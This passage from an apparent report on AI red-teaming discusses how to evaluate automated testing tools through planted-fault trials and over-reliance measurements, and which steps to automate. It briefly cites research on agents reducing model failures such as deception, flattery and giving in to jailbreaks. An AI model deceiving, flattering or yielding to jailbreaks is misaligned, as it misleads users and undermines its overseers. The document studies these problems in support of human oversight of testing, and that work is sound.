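People who don't know which method a tester used then check the reports against the planted faults. Suppose 40 testers find an average of 4.0 faults with their usual methods and 5.5 with the tool, and that the difference varies between testers with a standard deviation of 2.5. The standard error is 2.5 / √40 ≈ 0.4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.3 extra faults. With 12 testers, the same results would give an interval from −0.1 to 3.1, so the company couldn't rule out no difference. Most companies don't have 40 red teamers to spare, so they may need to pool results from several products.

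The company should also count false reports and the hours other staff spend checking them. It can ask whether testers liked the tool, but Amplio's ratings show that this is weak evidence that a tool works. Planted faults are also a limited test, because they include only problems that somebody thought of. Checking any unplanned faults that testers report would give some idea of whether the tool helps them find problems nobody expected.

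Over-reliance needs its own test. Suppose the tool suggests a verdict on each summary, and the company has a set of summaries on which experts have already agreed. Testers judge some of them without help and others with the tool's verdict on display. The results might look like this:

| | Testers correct without the tool | Testers correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the tool is right | 85% | 95% |
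| Cases where the tool is wrong | 85% | 55% |

If the tool is right 80% of the time, testers who use it are correct in 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55% = 87% of cases. That is slightly better than the 85% they achieve without it, so the tool would look successful in a trial that measured only average accuracy. But where the tool is wrong, the testers' error rate triples from 15% to 45%. The company may accept this if the tool's errors are scattered. If the tool mostly errs by mistaking threats for jokes, the harm falls on the people who receive those threats.

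The same figures show how accurate the tool must be before it helps. Testers break even when 95p + 55(1 − p) = 85, where p is the share of verdicts the tool gets right, so p = 0.75. A tool that is right 90% of the time on the maker's own examples could easily fall below 75% on a new product or in another language.

A two-hour session can't show how people will use the tool once they are used to it. The company could randomly choose six product teams to get the tool now and six to get it after six months, then compare the severe faults still open on launch day. It could also keep measuring over-reliance with little extra work by having reviewers record their own verdict before seeing the tool's in one flagged case in ten. If reviewers agree with the tool 96% of the time when they see its verdict first and 75% when they don't, the tool is changing many decisions, and the company needs to check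 whether those decisions are better. At the end, everyone should test a feature without the tool again to see whether they can still manage without it.

### Which steps to automate

The first reason to automate more is volume. People can't hold 2,300 test conversations for every new model, and few would want to rerun last year's attacks each week. With automated attackers, people also avoid writing some of the abuse themselves. Smaller companies may have no red team, so without an agent, even an imperfect one, they would often do no testing.

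Agents have also begun to help fix model failures. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for training methods to reduce ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. The methods still worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in conversations run by Petri, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. All ten failures were well known and already had tests. An agent can't fix a policy gap this way until someone has noticed it and decided what the right answer would be.

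The case for keeping judgement with people is that reviewers can understand a policy and still disagree about what is harmful, so someone has to decide whose view to follow. A model can predict what most reviewers would say, but the company remains answerable for that decision. Some of the practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed also feared that an agent brought in to help auditors would become a reason to do without them.

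In HAAC, people made the final decision on every flag and report, but they mostly passed on what the agents had written. Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think about and help that does the thinking for them. Suggested attacks were closer to the first kind, because an auditor still had to send the message and read the answer, while finished verdicts and reports were closer to the second. Experienced staff may be harder to influence, since the students were beginners with 12 minutes and most of the testers interviewed in China distrusted their automated tools.

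HAAC also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, which was far from the best model available in 2026. A better model would make fewer mistakes for people to accept. In the example above, if the tool's accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, testers would be correct 93% of the time even if they accepted its verdicts just as readily. So the case for automating plain questions, such as whether a summary mentions blood, gets stronger as models improve. It gets stronger more slowly for questions that experts disagree on, because there is no agreed answer to measure accuracy against.

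On present evidence, software should replay known attacks, run large numbers of variations, group similar cases and keep the records. It can also determine a test's outcome when that is a plain fact, such as whether an agent deleted a file. People should search for new attacks and test draft rules with software's help. Testers should write down a few ideas of their own before they see any suggestions, which takes little effort and may keep them from anchoring on those suggestions. Everyone in the *PersonaTeaming* study and about half of the HAAC auditors started unaided, but neither study tested whether this reduced anchoring. A reporting tool could fill in the conversation and the model version, and leave the auditor to explain the harm and who might suffer it.

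People should decide what counts as harm, how severe it is, which scenarios the agents will test, and whether to release the product. They also need to check the agents, preferably with planted faults and a judge from a different model family. For the hardest cases, reviewers should give their verdict before they see the machine's.
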